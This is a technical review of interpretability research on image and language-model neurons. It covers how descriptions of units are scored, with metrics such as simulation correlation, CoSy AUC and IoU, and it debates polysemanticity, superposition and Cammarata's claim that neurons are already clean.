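Oikarinen and Weng then adapted the simulation test used for language models. A second, larger SigLIP model estimates how well each concept fits each of the remaining images (10,000 for ImageNet), and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A single-phrase description counts as a formula with one concept. The table gives averages for units in or near the last layer before the output.

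| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Formula from labels | Formula from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

This test favors the formulas because they are fitted to predict activations accurately over the whole dataset, which is also what the test measures, while the older methods are designed to describe top images. A formula may also contain several concepts, but that can't fully explain the higher scores, because the SigLIP formulas for ViT-B/16 average only 1.8 concepts and still score twice as high as CLIP-Dissect.

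Using SigLIP as both explainer and simulator inflates the result. When a CLIP model was the simulator, the SigLIP formulas' score on the ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, still above CLIP-Dissect's 0.17. Oikarinen and Weng argue that the explainer and the simulator should be different models, because otherwise a description can score well due to a misunderstanding that both share.

Oikarinen and Weng also computed an ablation score on the ResNet-50, like the one Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2, where a perfect score is 1. The earlier methods scored between 0.014 and 0.022, and the SigLIP formulas scored 0.073, so even the best descriptions preserve little of what the units contribute to the classification. They consider three possible reasons: poor descriptions, a poor simulator, and units that have no simple description. They believe the last accounts for much of the difficulty.

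Low scores in early layers are clearly due in part to the simulator, SigLIP, which rates each image as a whole without locating the concept in it. In the first block of the ResNet-50, the SigLIP formulas score 0.23 and the other methods 0.10 or less, but even a correct description such as "diagonal edge" would probably score poorly, because nearly every photograph contains one somewhere.

In vision transformers, scores also depend on the type of unit. In the last block of ViT-B/16, the SigLIP formulas average 0.35 for hidden MLP neurons but only 0.15 for coordinates of the residual stream. Some MLP neurons score above 0.9, higher than any unit in the convolutional networks, while about 5 percent never activate.

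### CoSy: generated pictures against ordinary ones

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a description by turning it into pictures. Stable Diffusion XL makes 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. (For networks trained on scenes, "photo of" works better.) The network processes these images along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and CoSy compares the unit's mean activation on each image in two ways. One is the AUC, which treats the generated images as showing the concept and the control images as not showing it. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

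$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean on generated images} - \text{mean on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

If a unit averages 3 on the generated images and 1 on the controls, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the MAD is 4.

Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names 0.44 to 0.49. The true classes also had an average MAD of at least 6.5, against about zero for random ones. They then scored descriptions of 50 hidden units per network, from the second-to-last layer:

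| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so scoring by AUC favours it. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect is ahead in five of the six networks. The AUC that Zaigrajew and colleagues report for LINE is also the CoSy metric.

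MILAN scores little better than chance, but some of its descriptions may still be right. They include phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable anyway. That is a fair objection to "similar patterns", but "white areas" is clear enough and could be correct for some units. Both CoSy and the SigLIP simulation also reduce an activation map to its mean, which probably lowers MILAN's scores, because its exemplars come with masks around the most active regions.

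The two tests score the same method very differently. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect has an AUC of 0.95 in CoSy but a correlation of only 0.19 under simulation, where the maximum for both is 1. Images of the concept CLIP-Dissect names activate the unit, but the name is little help in predicting how the unit responds to other images.

### Which scores can detect a wrong description

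Oikarinen and colleagues looked for errors that a score can't detect. They collected 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies, and started from the correct labels for each unit. In the missing labels test, they removed half of the labels at random, which made the description too narrow. In the extra labels test, they gave the label to random other inputs until twice as many had it, which made the description too broad. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of units, both on real networks and on simulated ideal units.

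Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Recall failed the extra labels test for every unit. CoSy's AUC and mean activation difference failed the missing labels test because they fell for only 53 and 60 percent of real units, respectively.

The failures mostly come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 images, always with the same activation. The table shows scores for three descriptions of this unit, with AUC calculated as in CoSy and ties counted as half.

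| The description fits | Recall | AUC | Correlation | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly those 100 images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only 50 of them | 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| all 100 and 100 others | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The narrow description hardly lowers the AUC, because the 50 images it misses are a tiny fraction of the 99,950 that it doesn't fit. So if a unit responds to all cats, CoSy can't distinguish "black cat" from "cat". Polysemantic units have the same problem, since a description that names only one of a unit's two meanings can get a nearly perfect AUC.

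Switching CoSy to a better score, such as correlation, would penalize correct descriptions, because CoSy counts every control image as a negative example even though some of them show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with human ratings, then combining the two into an F1 score.

Correlation passes only if the test images are a fair sample. Many studies of language models, including that of Bills and colleagues, mix strongly activating inputs with random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 images of each kind, correlation fell for only 60 percent of units in the extra labels test. Such a small random sample can miss every image that an overly broad description gets wrong. In the example above, the broad description is wrong about 100 images in 100,000, so a random sample of 25 includes one of them only about one time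 in 40. In nearly every other sample, the description scores a perfect 1 instead of 0.71.

The team also tested how reliably each score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using units whose correct descriptions are known, such as output units. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about zero, correlation scored 0.88, CoSy's AUC 0.76, mean activation difference 0.70, recall 0.67, and correlation with the mixed sample 0.66. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may differ systematically from these units, and that a score that passes their tests isn't necessarily good.

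### Scoring the features of vision SAEs

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, bring the explainer-and-simulator procedure to sparse autoencoders for images. They trained three kinds of SAE on patch vectors from three vision transformers (DINOv2, a standard ViT and SigLIP), using three sets of pictures, which gives 27 combinations. The scoring has four steps:

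1. LLaVA captions each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the image. The prompt asks for texture, shapes and colours.
2. Gemma, as the explainer, receives the captions of five images that strongly activate a feature, with an activation from 0 to 10 for each cell, and names the common concept.
3. Gemma then acts as the simulator. It reads that concept and the captions of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and predicts the activation in each cell.
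4. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.16 for TopK SAEs, from 0.15 to 0.35 for standard SAEs, and from 0.28 to 0.43 for MP-SAEs. The scores didn't correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of SAE quality, such as how well the SAE rebuilds the original vectors.

When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions as a control, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, which shows that the score depends on what the captions say about each cell. They also asked 16 people to explain two features and predict their activations. Over 14 images, the scores of people and Gemma correlated at 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The correlation is encouraging, but two features are too few to show that the score matches human judgement in general. Gemma outscored the average participant on both features,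 0.66 to 0.51 for "branches" and 0.88 to 0.63 for "water".

A low score may mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the captions left out what matters, or that Gemma misread them. High scores can also mislead, because the explainer and the simulator are the same model and use captions from the same captioner. If LLaVA labels every brown texture "bark", Gemma could explain a feature as "bark" and predict its activations well, even though the feature also responds to brown fur.

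The test images are also a mix of strongly activating and random ones, which can hide the fact that a description is too broad. The grid reduces this problem somewhat, because even a strongly activating image has cells where the feature is inactive.

### Why scores from text and images can't be compared directly

Chiaburu and colleagues list their results next to published scores for SAEs on other data, which are about 0.15 for a text model and 0.63 to 0.66 for protein models. They say their results compare favourably with the text result. But such scores can differ because of the tests used. The table compares three tests whose scores are all correlations.

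| | Neurons of GPT-2 (Bills and colleagues) | *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* | Chiaburu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction for each | token | image | cell of a 4 × 4 grid |
| Test inputs | 5 to 10 text excerpts, often chosen for high activation | 10,000 random images for ImageNet | 5 strongly activating and 5 random images |
| Simulator | GPT-4, reading the text | SigLIP, receiving the image | Gemma, reading captions |
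| Description | a short text | up to ten weighted concepts | a concept in words |

The choice of inputs alone can change a score a great deal. The overly broad description scored 0.71 on all images and usually 1 on a mixed sample. The size of the predicted piece also matters, because a model can score well on tokens or grid cells by locating the active region within a text or image, which earns no credit when the prediction is for a whole image.

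The simulators also have different inputs. GPT-4 reads the same text that GPT-2 processed, so no information is lost. SigLIP receives the image but may score concepts differently than a person would, and Gemma receives only a caption. If LLaVA captioned every stripe pattern as "striped fabric", a feature for one particular pattern might score low in the captioned version, even if it were as consistent as any feature in a language model.

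A fair comparison between images and text would keep everything else as similar as possible. For instance, one could take a model that processes both, find units that respond to the same concept in each, and draw random samples in which the concept is equally common. The simulator would still have to be as good at recognizing images as at reading text, which one could check on units with known answers.

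### Giving credit for mechanism and downstream effect

In Oikarinen and colleagues' framework, each score depends only on the unit's activations on the test inputs and how well the description fits each input. Any description therefore gets the same score for two units with the same activations on those inputs, even if their weights differ.

If the two car units described earlier, one using windows and wheels and the other shiny paint, both output 2 on every car in the test set and zero on everything else, the description "cars, recognized from windows and wheels" would score the same for both, although it is wrong about the second. Even for the first unit, it would score no higher than "cars". Information from the weights can raise such a score only if it changes the predicted activations, as mentioning an inhibitor does when some test images contain that inhibitor. The ablation score has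 the same limit because the description still only has to predict activations, although those that affect the network's output are given more importance.

Setting an upstream unit to zero would distinguish the two car units (the numbers are invented):

| | Unit that uses windows and wheels | Unit that uses shiny paint |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on a car | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with the upstream wheel unit at zero | 1 | 2 |
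| The same, with the upstream paint unit at zero | 2 | 0 |

To turn this into a score, one could give a judge the description, along with exemplars of ten upstream units, and ask how much the activation would change if each unit were set to zero. The score would be the correlation between the predicted and real changes. In AlexNet's conv4, the real changes are easy to calculate, because removing an upstream unit subtracts its contribution from the sum before the ReLU. The images should be new to the explainer, which could otherwise copy the contributions it was given. The judge should also make predictions from the plain description "cars", since anyone would guess that a car unit depends on wheels. Only the improvement over those predictions would count in favour of the account of the mechanism.

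Testing a claim about a unit's downstream effects requires predicting which class scores will move when the unit is changed, then changing it. In the last hidden layer, the effect of removing a unit can be calculated by multiplying its activation by its weight to each class. If a unit has activation 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the class "carton", setting it to zero lowers that class's score, before the scores become probabilities, by 1.2. The label "Chinese text", which Bykov and colleagues gave to one unit, would do well in CoSy, but hardly anyone would predict from it that the unit supports "carton". A description that mentions cartons would help a judge choose the most affected class from a list of five, where guessing is right 20 percent of the time. For units in earlier layers, the experimenter would have to run the network with and without the unit.

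The judge should also be able to predict that nothing will change. That might be the right prediction for the fishing-related units in Bai and colleagues' satellite classifier, for example.

Oikarinen and colleagues consider explanations based on inputs and explanations based on outputs to be different but equally important problems, but they test only the first. They add that an ideal explanation might need a separate description for each. Each description would then need its own score, because an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

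## Whether a single unit has a single meaning

A short description of a unit can be correct only if the unit has a role simple enough to describe briefly. The best-known evidence that some units lack such a role is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 (4e:55), which Olah and colleagues found responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It became the standard example of a polysemantic unit.

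### Superposition

The leading explanation for such units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by assigning each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

Suppose the five concepts' directions are 72 degrees apart around a circle, and the two neurons' activations are the coordinates (which can be negative in this toy example). The next layer detects each concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction. If only concept 1 is present, the dot product is 1 for concept 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves only concept 1. But if concepts 1 and 3 are both present,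 the dot product is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for concept 2, which is absent. The scheme therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together, which would explain why a network might put cats and car fronts in the same unit.

If a layer represents more concepts than it has units, which is called superposition, some units must respond to several concepts. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two concepts could have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a layer of two units. Both concepts involve both units, but the directions are orthogonal and there are no more concepts than units.

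Olah and colleagues' second piece of evidence was the car detector whose signal spreads over units that mainly detect dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car among unrelated units. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and its researchers looked for better components.

### Longer descriptions, several descriptions, or other units

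Compositional Explanations (Mu and Andreas, 2020) still explains single units, but with longer descriptions. It starts with Network Dissection's masks for a unit and searches for a combination of labels, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that overlaps with them better than any single label does. Suppose a unit's masks cover 100 pixels, of which 40 are on cats, 40 on car fronts and 20 on other things, and each of the two labels covers 60 pixels in total. "Cat" then has an intersection over union of 40/120, or 0.33, while "cat or car front" has 80/140, or 0.57.

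However, a longer formula is only weak evidence that a unit has several meanings. Adding a label with "or" raises the score whenever, among the pixels the label newly covers, the ratio of those inside the mask to those outside it exceeds the current score. For a unit that scores 0.05, just above Network Dissection's threshold, a new label needs only slightly more than one such pixel inside the mask for every 20 outside. Also, if no label in the dataset means "V shape", the formula for a V-shape detector may be "cat or car front".

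PRISM, a 2025 method for language models, gives a unit several descriptions. It groups the texts that strongly activate the unit by similarity and has a language model describe each group. Doing the same with images risks finding too many meanings. An output unit for the class "bell pepper" responds to a red pepper on a white background, to a pile of yellow peppers, and to green peppers on the plant. These pictures look different enough to form separate groups, although the unit has one meaning.

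Sparse autoencoders analyze a layer in terms of learned directions instead of single units. Gorton (2024) trained them on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as the layer has channels, and found that at least some previously uninterpretable neurons help to represent interpretable features. The last of the five layers is mixed3b, well before mixed4e, so the result doesn't establish what 4e:55 does.

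### A second look at 4e:55

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 article and started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons, no longer accepts this account. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, that a network's own neurons are mostly legible and that he and others misread the main evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

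His new interpretation of 4e:55 came from its exemplars. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening the familiar grid of cats and cars and wondering for a few seconds what single thing it might show. He decided the unit detects a V shape. He says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such "pose" neurons, which respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. When he is stuck on a neuron, he tries to describe it without using groups of nouns.

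News reports list more images that fit this interpretation. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* mentions fox faces and V-shaped flames, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* names two things that don't activate the unit.

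| Picture | "Cat face or car front" predicts | "V shape" predicts | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | active | active | active |
| Front of a car, at an angle | active | active | active |
| V-shaped flames | inactive | active | active |
| Corner of a pool table | inactive | active | active |
| Snail's shell | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Dobermann's face | inactive | unclear | inactive |

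The flames and the pool table are evidence against the old description. The dobermann is harder to interpret because its narrow muzzle and often pointed ears might lead someone who had only the words "V shape" to expect it to activate the unit. The new description also has to cover the cat legs that Olah and colleagues reported.

IBTimes UK and Head Topics both report that rounded shapes inhibit the unit. Ordinary exemplars can't show inhibition, so the claim must rest on other evidence, such as weights or activations before the ReLU. Round shapes would naturally inhibit a V-shape detector, but would inhibit a unit that simply combined cats and cars only by coincidence.

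Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than "4e:55 is a V-shape detector", because a unit that detects cats and cars partly by their V shape might ignore a V drawn in ink.

A unit could plausibly respond to a shape regardless of which object has it. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair tested single units of an image classifier the way a physiologist tests cells. Many units were selective for the curvature of an object's boundary wherever the object appeared. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* noted that when neurons in layer 4e react to several concepts, those concepts usually look similar.

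### What training and weights add

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns new meanings related to the ones it already has. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each trigger is closely related to the one before it, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call it polysemantic.

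He also retrained InceptionV1 in its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They grew into what he calls "reasonable, adjacent territory". He uses training history mainly to show how two meanings came to share a neuron, which exemplars can't show. Knowing that history doesn't make the neuron easier to describe in a few words.

In his most informative comparison, Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the smaller ones have coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. Superposition would instead suggest that smaller networks pack more unrelated things into each neuron. He also trained a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and calls 99 to 100 percent of its last-layer neurons easily interpretable, compared with almost none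 in the original. That result applies to the retrained network, not to AlexNet.

Cammarata uses the connections between units to reinterpret the car circuit. The car signal reaches the dog units, but he says that no downstream unit recovers "car" from that combination of units, as one should if the network were storing "car" there. He adds that he and his colleagues showed only this one circuit of its kind, and that he knows of no other in print. If he is right about the downstream units, the circuit is no longer evidence for superposition, though superposition could still occur elsewhere.

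### Poles and percentages

The essay's best-known figure concerns the "poles" of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model. Many recent language models use a type of neuron called SwiGLU, which has two sets of incoming weights, $g$ and $u$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot\tilde r)\,(u\cdot\tilde r), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first factor acts as a gate. If $g\cdot\tilde r$ is 4, the gate is about 3.9, so the neuron outputs about 7.9 when $u\cdot\tilde r$ is 2 and about −7.9 when it is −2. A positive output adds the neuron's outgoing vector to the residual stream, and a negative output subtracts it. Each sign is called a pole, and the two poles can have different triggers. A ReLU unit in AlexNet or InceptionV1 has only the positive pole.

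Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He calls the audits preliminary and says the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines.

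The share with one main job is also higher when counted by pole than by neuron. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one main job at both poles, and many of these have a different job at each pole.

Hindustan Times reports a second audit, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from OpenAI's 2023 study. Using modern AI tools, he judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the result depends far more on the standard for having one main meaning than on which neurons were in the sample.

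The tools can also make a neuron look less consistent than it is. The one in the Qwen audits used only the text before each activation, and it attributed unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata also describes a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on Bengali text. The addresses, once decoded, and the Bengali, once translated, also contained "pr" words.

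People often compare these figures with the 1.7 percent of neurons that OpenAI's project found interpretable by what Cammarata calls its most generous measure. In a sample of 500, that would be eight or nine neurons, against about 350 in the new audit. But thezvi objects that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't comparable, and the standards do differ in several ways.

| Share | Network | What the researchers counted | Standard |
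|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | Automatic explanations, scored by how well they predict activations |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |

The same neuron can fail the 2023 test and pass the newer ones. It may fail the 2023 test because GPT-4 explained it poorly, or because a good explanation didn't predict how strongly it fires on each word. Judging that a neuron has "one main meaning" doesn't require that prediction. Only the two GPT-2 XL figures come from the same network, and even those differ in both explainer and standard.

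The LessWrong summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35 percent of neurons, and that a new activation function raised this to 60 percent. Cammarata notes that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model. The models differed as well as the tests, but the results suggest that "interpretable" means different things in different studies.

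### The technical paper and the objections

Goodfire published the technical companion announced in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and define a neuron's meaning by what it does in circuits. They trace which upstream neurons drive each activation and which downstream neurons use it, then group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest, but they describe some as "genuinely polysemantic", so the paper supports a more moderate claim than the essay's title.

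Research agents ran experiments and wrote the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text 95 percent of the time. This test is lenient, because "American states" would usually pass as a description of a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a stricter test, another model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and these predictions undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

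Both results focus on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that weak activations matter little in their model, a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. When they kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in the chosen blocks, the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by 2.9 percent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models. With the same 2.9 percent limit, the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5 percent of its neurons on each token, and the smallest 37.9 percent. The share falls with size, but the number of neurons rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the larger model has so many more. Goodfire's test also left untouched one block that is always on. When inneratom-ai counted that block as well, the share kept under Goodfire's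 rule was about 18 percent. A test of the 90 percent claim itself is still to come.

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, that several of its examples still look polysemantic, and that the essay does not significantly change the big picture. The "diy" neuron shows why the objection to the definition is strong. If each new trigger only has to be related to an earlier one, a chain of such steps can join almost anything, and very few neurons could count as having several meanings.

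Cammarata thinks that what counts as one thing matters little, and that why meanings share a neuron matters more. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. This makes sense for someone who wants to know whether networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but a correct short description still has to list two or three things, so Nanda's point holds for that purpose.

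Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that nobody can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and separate descriptions of the two would not reveal this. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups. Cammarata's essay offers a partial answer: explanations constrain one another like the words of a crossword, so the work gets easier as more are filled in. This helps only if most of the neighbouring explanations are right.

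Other critics question how much the essay shows. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, ask the narrower question of how often a language-model neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. They found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John". A neuron like this may look polysemantic because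 its exemplars are unrelated, yet have a single meaning in its outgoing weights.

### Telling one broad concept from several

Whether 4e:55 has one meaning or several is partly a matter of definition, but the two interpretations lead to different predictions about new images. Someone who has never seen the exemplars could use the phrase "V shape" to sort new images before anyone records the activations. The set should include V shapes without cats or cars, and cats and cars without V shapes, such as a car seen from the side.

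Finding a V in every exemplar isn't enough. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 photographs strongly excite the unit, and all 500 contain a V shape, but so do 4,500 others. The intersection over union for "V shape" is then only 0.10. If "cat face or car front" fits 800 photographs, including 400 of the 500, it scores 400/900, or 0.44. The old description would predict the unit better, even though the new one fits every exemplar. (The numbers are invented.)

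Weights can show whether the cat and the car excite the unit for the same reason. Here are the contributions of three upstream units in two invented versions of 4e:55:

| Upstream unit | One shape: cat | One shape: car | Two meanings: cat | Two meanings: car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped contour | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cat ears and fur | 0.2 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Headlights and bonnet | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 |
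| Sum | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The two versions respond identically to these pictures. But if the experimenter sets the contour unit to zero, the first version almost stops responding to both the cat and the car, while the second version's responses hardly change.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses circuits in a similar way for image models. It finds the part of the network responsible for each of a unit's meanings and splits the unit into "virtual" neurons, each with one meaning. In the invented example, this should split the second version in two and leave the first whole.

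Neither outcome is conclusive. The shared upstream unit could respond to cats and cars for unrelated reasons, and the experimenter would then have to repeat the comparison one layer further back. A unit can also respond to separate causes and still represent one concept. For example, a unit that detects cars from any angle may use wheels for a side view and headlights for a front view, and few people would say it has two meanings.

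Both tests should also include pictures that activate the unit only moderately, because a second meaning may not appear among the top exemplars. For InceptionV1's curve units, *Curve Detectors* describes sorting pictures from different levels of activation and checking which parts of each picture caused the activation. The same check on 4e:55 would show whether the weaker activations come from blunter V shapes or from cats and cars with no V in them.
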